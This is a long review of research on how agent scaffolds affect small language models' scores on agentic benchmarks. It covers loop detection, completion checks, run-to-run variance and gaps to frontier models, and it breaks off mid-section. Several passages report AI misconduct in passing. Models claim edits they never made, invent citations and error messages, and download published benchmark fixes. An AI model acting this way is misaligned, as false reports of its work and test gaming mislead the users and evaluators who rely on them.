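Choosing the best of several runs only works if at least one of them produced something, and small models often finish without producing anything. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested five scaffolds with four small models, and 127 of 357 usable runs left none of the files the task required. In 85 of those 127 runs the software exited normally, so a check for crashes or timeouts would have missed them.

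A scaffold can repair a failure by removing an obstacle that kept the model from using an ability it already had. It can also do part of the work in ordinary code, but only where someone knew in advance what code to write. Where neither is possible, the user has to train the model further or switch to a better one.

### Five scaffolds on one graphics card

The tasks resembled office and research work, such as cleaning a dataset or checking a manuscript's claims against its own tables, and each required the model to produce a set of named files. A program scored these files from 0 to 1, without using the model's own account of its work. Runs that exceeded the time limit scored zero.

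Each scaffold was a complete product with its own prompts and tools. Wang and Huang built one of them, Mingbird, for models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The developers of goose and OpenCode designed them for large cloud models. Pi is a minimal kit with four tools, and mini-swe-agent acts only through shell commands. The table gives mean scores over the 18 tasks.

| Model | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
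|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.75B | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3.5, 1.9B | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| Granite 4.2, 3.7B | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| Qwen3.5, 4.7B | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.150 |
| Runs with no required file | 4 of 70 | 15 of 72 | 26 of 71 | 32 of 72 | 50 of 72 |

With Mingbird, the smallest model scored higher than the 1.9-billion-parameter model did with any other scaffold. But these scores are noisy. Two repeats of the same combination gave 0.503 and 0.431 instead of 0.664.

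Wang and Huang also wrote the tasks and the scoring program, which may favour their own scaffold. Their earlier paper, *Mingbird* (2026), offers a partial check. They ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on τ²-bench, an independent test in which an agent serves a simulated customer by operating a company's database. The model completed 86% of the 278 tasks with Mingbird, 74% with OpenCode and 79% with the benchmark's own basic agent. Mingbird's lead over OpenCode was about 12 points, compared with 41 points for a model of the same size on Wang and Huang's own tasks. The advantage looks real but much smaller on tasks that somebody else wrote.

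### Malformed tool calls

A tool call has to follow an exact format, usually JSON, a notation for named fields and values. Small models sometimes leave out a required field or write a price as text where the tool expects a number. The usual repair is constrained decoding. Before the model picks each fragment of a word, the software sets the probability of any fragment that couldn't lead to a valid call to zero.

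*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested this method on five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Without constraints, 79% to 100% of outputs had a valid format, depending on the model, and adding constraints brought this to 100% for all five. The constraints often corrected the content too. Two models that had written the prices on a receipt in the wrong form went from getting no fields correct to getting all of them correct, which shows that they had read the receipt properly.

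Constraints didn't fix other mistakes. One request needed both a web search call and an email call, but Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without constraints. Constraints can force a model to fill in a field, but they can't supply the content. Under one constraint system, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Constraining the output format can also do harm. *Repair, Not Improvement* notes that a format allowing only tool names can exclude the correct answer when the model should call no tool. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that constraints hurt small models when they turned an obvious format error into a correctly formatted but wrong decision, which a scaffold is less likely to catch. Yet *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that enforcing a format never hurt when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same, and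 that it improved results by up to 17.4%. These findings are compatible if the harm comes from choosing a bad format rather than from enforcing it. In *The Constraint Tax*, formats that left room for a written rationale improved accuracy.

Sometimes the simplest repair is to change the format required for the model's replies. mini-swe-agent expects a block of shell code in every reply and ends the run after repeated violations. This happened in 16 of 18 runs with the 4.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same model scored 0.968 with Mingbird, which let it call tools in JSON. None of the runs with the smaller Granite model ended this way, so the problem depended more on model family than on size.

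### Repeated actions

The clearest example of released ability comes from a task in which the smallest model, using pi, tried to list the contents of a folder. The test machine ran Windows, and the command failed because the folder's path contained a space and the model hadn't put the path in quotation marks. The model issued the command 274 times, nearly always in exactly the same form. Each failure added 113 tokens to the history, until the context window was full and the run stopped with nothing written.

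Mingbird has a separate tool for listing folders and tells the model which operating system it is using. It also counts repeated calls:

1. After three failures of one tool in a row, it suggests a different approach.
2. After five calls in a row to one tool, it sends a reminder, at most three times per task.
3. After eight calls in a row to one tool, including four identical ones, it disables that tool for the rest of the task.
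4. After six empty replies in a row, it resets the context.

On the same folder task, the same model also got stuck repeating a call in Mingbird. The scaffold disabled that call and, after ten more attempts, cut the history from 7,033 tokens to 2,237. The model then wrote the file and scored 0.786.

When Wang and Huang removed the rule that disables a tool but kept the other safeguards, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.411. On eight of the 18 tasks, the model wrote a required file only when the rule was in place. There were no tasks on which it wrote one only when the rule was removed. Individual scores changed by 0.37 on average when the team repeated a run, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But if the rule made no difference, a split as lopsided as eight to none would occur in about one in 128 experiments.

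Such rules miss some loops. In one run described in the October paper, a 4-billion-parameter model alternately loaded two sets of instructions until it reached the step limit. Consecutive calls always had different arguments, so Mingbird never disabled the tool. The developers tried a broader rule but dropped it because it also interrupted runs where consulting several sets of instructions made sense.

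### Lost context

A model loses track of its task when the history outgrows the context window, or when important details are buried in text that no longer matters. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) tested open models of up to 8 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. Depending on the model, between 1 and 62 of the 200 long-context conversations overflowed the window, and each overflow counted as a failure.

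Scaffolds usually respond by summarising old history, and Mingbird then reinserts the plan. Mingbird also loads only the tool definitions that seem relevant, which saves space from the start. This saves time too, since a 2-billion-parameter model given 256 tools spent 34 seconds per turn processing the prompt. However, the scaffold may leave out a tool that the model needs.

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much perfect record-keeping would help Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters play three simple games. In one, the model deletes items from a list, and each deletion shifts the positions of the items that follow. A program could give the model an exact description of the current state, and could also delete the old history. How much either aid helped depended on the game and the model, so compression is a less dependable repair than loop detection, even when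 the summary contains no mistakes.

Compression can remove information that a model needs. For its smallest models, Mingbird keeps only the last 2,500 characters of a command's output and advises the model to save longer output to a file. Wang and Huang tested this on two tasks where the crucial lines came before the part that was kept. On one, a 2-billion-parameter model followed the advice, and its average score rose from 0.48 to 0.62. On the other, the same model did not follow the advice and reported three plausible error messages that were not in the log, and its score fell from 1.00 to 0.35. The developers concluded that the scaffold should save long output to a file automatically.

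### Poor plans

Rakhsha and colleagues tested planning directly by giving models a correct plan and changing nothing else. They used games in which a program can compute the best move at any point. Before each move, the program described a small subtask that required no thinking ahead. Of the aids they tested, only this one consistently improved success, so planning was a bottleneck for these models. But the program did the planning, so the improvement does not show that the models could have planned better themselves.

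*GAVEL* (2026) describes a more practical version, in which software checks a model's plan against a graph of the environment and corrects the plan. The table shows the share of long tasks that two small models completed.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own plan | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Model replans after seeing the error | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| Software repairs the plan, no replanning | 67.7% | 76.2% |
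| Software repair and replanning | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Both models could correct many of their own plans after seeing what was wrong, so the feedback brought out an ability they already had. But the 4-billion-parameter model stayed about 20 points behind the larger one until software took over part of the repair, which cut the gap to 3 points. Software can do this because the graph shows which actions are possible, but a repository with an unexplained bug has no such graph.

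Even a correct plan may add little if the agent has other problems. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, gave agents prewritten plans for retail tasks in τ²-bench. As a control, they replaced the plan with an equally long string of shuffled words from the company's policy. The real plans raised success by 7 points, mostly on complex tasks. The models tested included DeepSeek Flash and Kimi, so the result is not specific to small models.

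Another way to isolate the effect of planning is to change the planner and keep the same executor. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on web tasks, in every combination of planner and executor. Pairs of different models generally did better than one model in both roles. Small models may not benefit, though. None of the three is known to be small, and Lee and Choi's small computer-use agents did worse with separate planners.

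Many scaffolds keep a task list outside the model's context so that the plan isn't lost when the context is compressed, but the model still has to write a useful plan. Mingbird reminds the model to update this list before finishing, but in the November study the reminder changed average scores by between −0.079 and +0.095, with no consistent direction. Mingbird can also hand independent items to separate model calls once the list has at least four unfinished items. On a task with six documents to summarise, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote a short, generic plan in all six runs, so Mingbird never used separate calls.

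### Stopping before the work exists

Small models often mark a task as finished when files are missing, much as Lee and Choi's agents did with screenshots. To catch this, Mingbird runs executable completion checks when the model signals that it is done. The scaffold looks for the promised files, compares the plan with the work and runs any tests it finds. If a check fails, it keeps the run going and gives the model the next action. In the October paper's main comparison, Mingbird kept the model from stopping at least once in 40 of 72 runs, and 20 of those 40 went on to produce every required file.

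Wang and Huang expected these checks to explain Mingbird's lead, but their November experiment did not support this. Switching off all six checks lowered the average score by 0.080 at 0.75 billion parameters and 0.117 at 1.9 billion, but neither drop was statistically significant. With the two larger models, the score barely changed. The smallest model's main problem was getting stuck, and a check at the end of a run can't help a model that gets stuck before reaching it.

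The benefit was clearer in the October paper. With Gemma 4 E2B, counted there as a 2-billion-parameter model, switching off four checks lowered the score by 0.106, and switching off the task-list reminder as well brought the loss to 0.152. That experiment ran each task three times, which made a moderate effect easier to detect. The loss of 0.106 is close to the 0.117 measured at 1.9 billion parameters in November. In that test, three of 18 runs ended with no files when the checks were off, and none did when they were on. The checks probably help some models of about 2 billion parameters, but they do little for a model that already finishes its work.

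Checking that a file exists is much easier than checking that its content is right. On a literature review, the smallest model listed 28 article identifiers, 22 of them invented, and still received a perfect score. Two reviewers who did not know the scores later examined 34 results with perfect scores, and both judged the content wrong in eight of them.

A model can review the result instead. Zhang and colleagues had each agent's own model read the last few messages and decide whether to accept the result. The models rejected 61% of the wrong results, but also 17% of the correct ones. This review happens after the agent has acted, so rejecting a result does not reverse a refund the agent may already have issued.

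### Tool use over many turns

Tests of single tool calls miss much of the difference between models. EngGPT2, an Italian model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, scored only 1% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. It could make sensible calls turn after turn, but often got a detail wrong that made the whole task fail. *UniToolCall* (2026) similarly reports that every conversation in its strictest multi-turn test contained an error, although the models often chose the right tool on individual turns.

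Model size matters more when the model has to find the right tools in a large set. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) reports the following success rates on long tasks of this kind.

| Model | Success |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |

The Qwen3 and Llama models are older than the others, so size accounts for only part of the gap. Small models can do well when the tools are few and the rules are written down. On τ²-bench, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model completed 68% of retail tasks, 74% of airline tasks and 93% of telecom tasks with the benchmark's basic agent. With Mingbird, it completed 76%, 74% and 100%. In this setting, most of the ability came from the model and its training.

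Training can improve small models further. In *ISE* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on recorded multi-turn tasks raised its BFCL score from 40.1 to 45.4, above the 43.1 scored by the 32-billion-parameter version. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) reports that its fine-tuned models of 4 billion parameters and above beat the 60% reported for GPT-5.5 on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks. High scores on BFCL do not always carry over to other work. One of the *Trajectory2Gym* models and another fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model both scored 68% on the basic multi-turn tasks, but their scores differed by 47.5 points on τ²-bench, where later actions must agree with what the agent has already learned and changed.

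### Instructions that a model cannot follow

Some scaffolds give the model a procedure to follow. In *Humains-Junior*, Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) told models to analyse what a document did and did not establish before answering a question about it. On 100 questions, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 85.3% but lowered that of GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model of undisclosed size, from 67.3% to 62.3%. A five-point drop on 100 questions could be chance, though the team attributed it to GPT-4o-mini's failure to follow the procedure.

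Their 500-question test of Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, is more informative. Adding the procedure to the prompt raised accuracy from 55.0% to 58.5%, which was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning the model on conversations that used the procedure left accuracy at 55.0% when the prompt did not include it. Combining the fine-tuning with the prompt raised accuracy to 72.7%. The fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to follow the procedure, which the prompt alone could not do. The authors work for the company that developed the method, and the test involved answering questions about a document, which is not agentic work.

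Wang and Huang found a similar limit in agentic tasks. They added an instruction to reread the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. With Gemma 4 E2B, Mingbird's score fell from 0.845 to 0.801 and goose's from 0.327 to 0.281, though both changes could be due to chance. For a model this small, checking the files in code helped more than telling the model to check them.

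## Do better scaffolds close the gap with large models?

A scaffold that repairs a small model's failures can usually run a large model too, so the gap between them narrows only if the small model gains more. Wang and Huang narrowed the gap among models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters with their scaffold, though they tested it on tasks they had written themselves. Testing whether this holds more widely requires running weak and strong models in the same scaffolds on the same tasks.

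### Issue repair and open-ended work

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *PaCoRe*, made such a comparison in *Beyond the Model* with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. They ran each model in two scaffolds that Wang and Huang also tested, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Mini-SWE-agent provides only a shell, while OpenCode is a full product with separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. None of the ten models is known to be small, so the weaker ones are mostly older large models.

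The models attempted three kinds of work. In 300 tasks drawn from SWE-bench Pro, they had to fix reported bugs. In 70 drawn from ProgramBench, they had to write a whole program that behaves like an existing compiled one. In the 54 tasks in GitTaskBench, they had to do a practical job with the help of an existing repository.

On the bug reports, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.7 points with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. The trend is similar in public leaderboard results, where OpenHands, another full scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

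The pattern was less regular among the DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1 gained little from OpenCode, and the middle models gained more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% without it. A model may need some skill with tools before a complex scaffold helps it. In OpenCode, R1 took only nine steps per task on average, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent.

On the open-ended benchmarks, stronger models gained more. Only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode on ProgramBench. On GitTaskBench, Qwen models began to benefit at Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek models at DeepSeek-V3.1. The same scaffold change therefore tended to narrow the gap on repairs and widen it on open-ended work.

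Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because a repair usually follows a familiar routine and touches a few functions, while a ProgramBench task can require tens of thousands of lines of code. They also suspect that developers have trained recent models specifically on repairs, which would make those models less dependent on a scaffold for repairs.

A second experiment supports the result for repairs. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the very large GLM 5.1 and the cheaper Qwen 3.6-flash on 350 bug reports in eight groups of programming languages. With a scaffold called GenericAgent, GLM resolved 62.9% and Qwen 38.5%. With another, Hermes Agent, GLM resolved 73.1% and Qwen 62.8%, so the gap fell from 24 percentage points to 10.

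### What each part of a scaffold adds

To find out where such gains come from, Hu's team built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with five optional parts:

- tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files
- a task list
- context compression
- written guides that the model loads when it wants them
- subagents, which are separate calls to the model that handle part of the job and report back.

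The team tested each part on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with its two strongest models. The table shows the change from mini-SWE-agent's scores, which were 42.9 with Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools only | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Task-specific subagents only | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Context compression only | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts of NanoHarness | +7.4 | +6.2 |
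| OpenCode | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Claude Code | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The task list gave both models small gains, and the guides helped DeepSeek more than Qwen. Subagents helped only when they had jobs that suited the benchmark, such as studying the original program or comparing its behaviour with the copy's. General subagents for architecture, coding or testing lowered both models' scores, although they increased tool calls by more than half. The gain from subagents may therefore not carry over to other work unless someone designs new subagents for it.

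Better scaffolding mainly improved how agents investigated the program they had to copy. In one case, an agent in mini-SWE-agent ran 133 small experiments on the original program, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran 43 experiments and its copy passed 68%. In another case, the agent ran three experiments before it started writing, and its copy passed 62%. In NanoHarness, it ran 45 first and its copy passed 75%.

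Context compression cut the text sent to the model by more than half, but it probably also removed requirements and details that the agent needed later. Compression may be harder to avoid with small models, because memory on a consumer graphics card limits how much history they can keep. It can help when space is short. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which a package for managing context nearly doubled a small model's score in a window of 20,000 tokens.

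NanoHarness came within about two points of both commercial-grade products, so a few well-chosen parts account for most of the benefit. The experiment included no small or weak models, so it is unknown how much each part would help them.

### General questions and everyday tasks

Other comparisons differ on which models benefit. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before testing that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Five commercial models answered questions from GAIA's first two levels using three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is the ordinary agent loop. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plans, acts and judges its own answer in three separate roles. In the third, the model writes a plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

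On the harder level, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 56% with ReAct to 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 31% to 51%. The gap between them grew from 24 points to 33. These figures exclude attempts that hit a fault in the provider's interface. If those attempts count as failures, the gap still grows, to 27 points.

But ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole change. The other two scaffolds shared a set of tools. Moving from Planner-Actor-Rater to the plan-first scaffold lowered Opus's score by one point and Haiku's by 26. In this cleaner comparison, Haiku, the weaker model, was more sensitive to the choice of scaffold, as Starace had predicted. But it gained less than Opus did from the best scaffold.

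In *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), the choice of scaffold hardly mattered on average. Twelve models attempted 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings, in five scaffolds. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across scaffolds. The model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the scaffold for 0.4%. Most of the rest came from particular pairings of model and scaffold and from chance.

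Those percentages depend on which models are included. Among the five strongest, which had similar scores, the model accounted for 65.6% and the scaffold for 16.5%. But no scaffold brought the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, above 21.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored at least 55% with every scaffold. Pi, the minimal scaffold that worked badly for Wang and Huang's smallest model, did as well on average in these tests as the best of the larger products. Koc and colleagues did not test small open-weight models, which may need more help than Pi gives.

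### Scaffolds written by stronger models

The largest gains for a weaker model come from an experiment on short questions. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked various models to write scaffolds to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what people in short scenarios believe or want. Each scaffold-writing model could practise on 195 examples with answers, and the team then tested its scaffold on a much larger hidden set.

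GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy rose from 0.488 without a scaffold to 0.763 across 57 scaffolded runs, and the best run reached 0.912. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619, but without a scaffold.

The team also had five of the builders write scaffolds for Gemini-3.5-flash, which started at 0.761. With scaffolds from those five builders, GPT-5.4-mini rose to 0.750 and Gemini to 0.871, so the gap shrank from 27 points to 12. The scaffolds removed about half of each model's errors. As in mathematics, the weaker model gained more points mainly because it had more errors to remove.

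Much of the improvement came from ordinary code that sorted the questions by type, enforced the answer format and sometimes worked out the answer by rule. In one of the four question sets, the answer depended on whether a character had seen something change, and some scaffolds got every question right by applying that rule. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote useful scaffolds for itself, which raised its average to 0.681.

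Such methods need examples with known answers and questions that fall into recurring types. An unfamiliar bug comes with neither, so these gains are weak evidence about long agentic work.

### Gains that come from the measurement

Some reported gains reflect how well a scaffold connects to a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in the same scaffold, OpenClaw, with two different adapters, the software that passes tasks in and collects finished work. The model resolved 19.3% of the bug reports with a bare adapter and 71.2% with a full one, which collected the edits directly from the repository. The benchmark could not apply 69% of the patches from the bare adapter to the code. A comparison between a poorly connected scaffold and a well-connected one could therefore show a large gain even if the agent were no better at repairing code.

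Grading rules can have a similar effect. In ShellBench's restaurant task, models chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152. Most of the other attempts failed because the model didn't name the files it had used. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for that reason alone in eight of nine attempts with one scaffold and in one of nine with another.

Chance also produces apparent gains. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores for identical set-ups varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at the setting meant to make a model's output least random.

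Suppose a developer runs five equally good scaffolds once each, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest and lowest scores will differ by $2.33\times1.5$, or about 3.5 points. The developer could publish that difference as an improvement although none exists. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a real gain of 2 points takes about nine runs, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. Detecting half the gain takes four times as many runs because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

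An average score can stay stable across runs while results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs with the same GLM-5.1 setup gave almost the same overall score, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of a long business software task and 0.10 in another. Benchmarks of long tasks usually contain few tasks, so these swings are less likely to cancel out.

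### Swapping a scaffold or running it again

Liu and Han ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated many runs with nothing changed, so they could compare the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of rerunning the same setup. Their long set contains the 45 tasks that human annotators expected to take an hour or more, and their ordinary set contains 447 shorter ones.

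On the long tasks, changing the scaffold typically switched the outcome of 13% of tasks between pass and fail. Rerunning the same scaffold also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%. No scaffold reliably beat the others on a particular set of tasks. In a test with two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which a pair of scaffolds had different outcomes on a task in both runs. The same scaffold passed both times in five of these cases, and a different one passed each time in the other seven.

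On the ordinary tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models (90% interval: −0.9 to +1.2). Yet Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

Some pairings of model and scaffold showed larger differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on ordinary tasks. In 34 runs, OpenCode's length limit cut off the model's reply, and the scaffold did not prompt it to continue. All but one of those runs failed, mostly without any change to the code. Claude Code's limit interrupted 52 runs, but the scaffold prompted the model to continue, and only one failed because of the cutoff.

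With a higher limit, OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 in 146 attempts, though chance could explain the difference. The problem looks like a fault that a developer can repair, not a limit on the small model's ability. OpenCode isn't generally worse than mini-SWE-agent either. It led by 14 points on the long tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Liu and Han ran through its vendor's service.

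At the measured rate of disagreement, a single comparison on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. With fewer than 55 tasks, the chance of detection stays below 80% for a difference of any size. This weakens part of Hu and colleagues' case. They report no reruns, GitTaskBench has only 54 tasks, and chance could explain why OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points to 2.7 on 300 bug reports. The NanoHarness results are more reliable because the main parts had effects of similar size on two models.

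Liu and Han tested three scaffolds, all mature coding products, so their results don't rule out large gains from replacing a poor scaffold, such as those found by Zheng and colleagues and by Wang and Huang. Switching from one competent scaffold to another seems to add little to success rates, though it can change the cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest, without detectably better results.

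### The same models on short and long repairs

Liu and Han's two task sets also allow a direct comparison of small and large models at different task lengths. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time. It passed 67% to 72% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the scaffold and run, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95%. Of the 45 long tasks, the Qwen model passed 10 to 15 and Opus passed 36 to 38.

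Qwen3.8-27B did better than the 35-billion-parameter model. It passed 70% to 79% of the ordinary tasks and 14 to 20 of the long ones. It may have done better because all 27 billion of its parameters are active at once, though it also belongs to a later generation.

The next table averages the runs and gives equal weight to each scaffold. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Long tasks | Gap to Opus, ordinary | Gap to Opus, long |
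|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 26% | 25 | 56 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76% | 39% | 18 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83% | 53% | 11 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 82% | – | – |

In percentage points, the gap more than doubles for every model. This supports the sceptics' claim that small models trail much further behind on long tasks. But compounding errors alone would widen the gap, so the result doesn't show that small models have a special weakness that appears only on long tasks.

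By the compounding formula, $\ln S=t\ln p$ for a success rate $S$ over $t$ steps with step accuracy $p$. Dividing the small model's figure by the large model's removes the length of the task:

$$\frac{\ln S_{\text{small}}}{\ln S_{\text{large}}}=\frac{\ln p_{\text{small}}}{\ln p_{\text{large}}}$$

When errors are rare, this ratio is roughly the number of fatal mistakes the small model makes for each one the large model makes. If only task length changes, the ratio should stay the same.

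For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the ratio is $\ln 0.691/\ln 0.939\approx5.9$ on ordinary tasks and $\ln 0.263/\ln 0.825\approx6.9$ on long ones. The ratio rises from 4.4 to 4.8 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 3.0 to 3.3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A roughly constant disadvantage at each step would therefore account for most of the widening of the gap.

But the evidence for a constant ratio is weak. If the 45 long tasks were a random sample of such work, the true ratio for the 35-billion-parameter model could be anywhere from about 3 to 15. The estimate also depends heavily on the few tasks that Opus failed. In Liu and Han's first round of runs, every model failed the same eight long tasks. If faulty tests caused some of those failures, the true ratio on long tasks is higher.

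Measured instead in odds, the measure behind METR's logistic curve, Opus's advantage over the 35-billion-parameter model roughly doubles, from 7 to 1 on ordinary tasks to 13 to 1 on long ones. Longer repairs may contain harder steps as well as more steps, and these data can't separate the two effects.

A constant ratio also doesn't show that the risk of failure is the same at every moment, because the Weibull curve from Ord's later analysis predicts a constant ratio too if both models have the same $k$. But the Weibull curve implies a larger difference in time horizons. With a constant risk, a ratio of 6 to 7 means that Opus's horizon is six to seven times as long. With $k=0.6$, it is $6^{1/0.6}$ to $7^{1/0.6}$ times as long, or about 20 to 26 times.

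The results are also uncertain because SWE-bench Verified dates from 2024, and any of the models may have seen the published fixes for its bugs in training. When Liu and Han first allowed web access, the Qwen and DeepSeek models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 runs, compared with 4 of 445 for Claude models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access, but this doesn't remove the effect of any fixes the models learned in training.

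The Qwen models also ran at 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, the larger one takes about 70 gigabytes of memory, more than a typical consumer graphics card has. A compressed copy would fit but might do slightly worse.

Choosing each model's best scaffold barely narrows the gap on long tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did best in mini-SWE-agent, with 31%, and Opus did best in OpenCode, with 84%, so the gap falls only from 56 points to 53. Qwen3.8-27B reached 44% in Claude Code, 40 points behind Opus's best score. Unlike Mingbird, none of these scaffolds was designed around the weaknesses of small models, so a specialised one might still narrow the gap further.

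## Are small models catching up on long tasks?

Small models and frontier models are both getting much better at long tasks, so the gap between them may not shrink. Liu and Han measured that gap at only one point in time with their repairs. Comparing successive generations of models shows how it changes.

### What each generation can do

*ReTerm* (2026) lists scores for two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, and the first Qwen3.5 models followed in February 2026.

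| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (not small) | 49.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (frontier) | 68.5% | 80.6% |

Qwen3.5-4B scores more than twice as high as Qwen3-32B on the command-line tasks, with an eighth of the parameters. The scores may not all come from the same scaffold, but a jump this large within a year must come mostly from better training.

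Newer models near the top of the small range have done better. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B resolved 64% to 68% of SWE-bench Verified when one of two scoring models picked the best of four or eight runs. NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra resolved 58% to 62% with the same scorers. Qwen3.8-27B scored about 73% across Liu and Han's ordinary and long repairs combined. That is close to the 74.2% that *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists for Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model from November 2025, though leaked fixes may have inflated the small model's score.

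A small practical test shows the same trend. Couch (2026), in *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding*, asked models in an ordinary coding scaffold to do one simple refactor, which means reorganising code without changing its behaviour. In December 2025, no model that ran comfortably on Couch's laptop succeeded even once. By April 2026, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B each succeeded in nine runs out of ten. In September, IBM's Granite 4.2 8B succeeded in eight out of ten, matching GPT-4.1, a commercial model from April 2025. Ornith 1.5 9B succeeded in six.

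Three models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer failed every time. Granite 4.2 3B never called an editing tool, though its output usually said it had made the change. The scaffold may have contributed to these failures, because in Wang and Huang's tests a Granite 4.2 model of similar size failed completely in OpenCode but did well in Mingbird. Couch also thinks a scaffold designed to use fewer tokens might help models of this size.

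The refactor needs only a few tool calls, so it tests basic agentic skill rather than long work. Still, Ornith averaged 27 calls per run, and it often broke the code, kept testing and eventually repaired it. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate, since eight successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

Small models can now also work through a terminal without much help from special tools. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B attempted 729 business tasks using web pages, prepared tools or a terminal. Both models did best with the terminal on every platform. Prepared tools beat web pages in only three of six comparisons, even though a model using them doesn't have to find out how each service accepts requests.

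### How many months behind?

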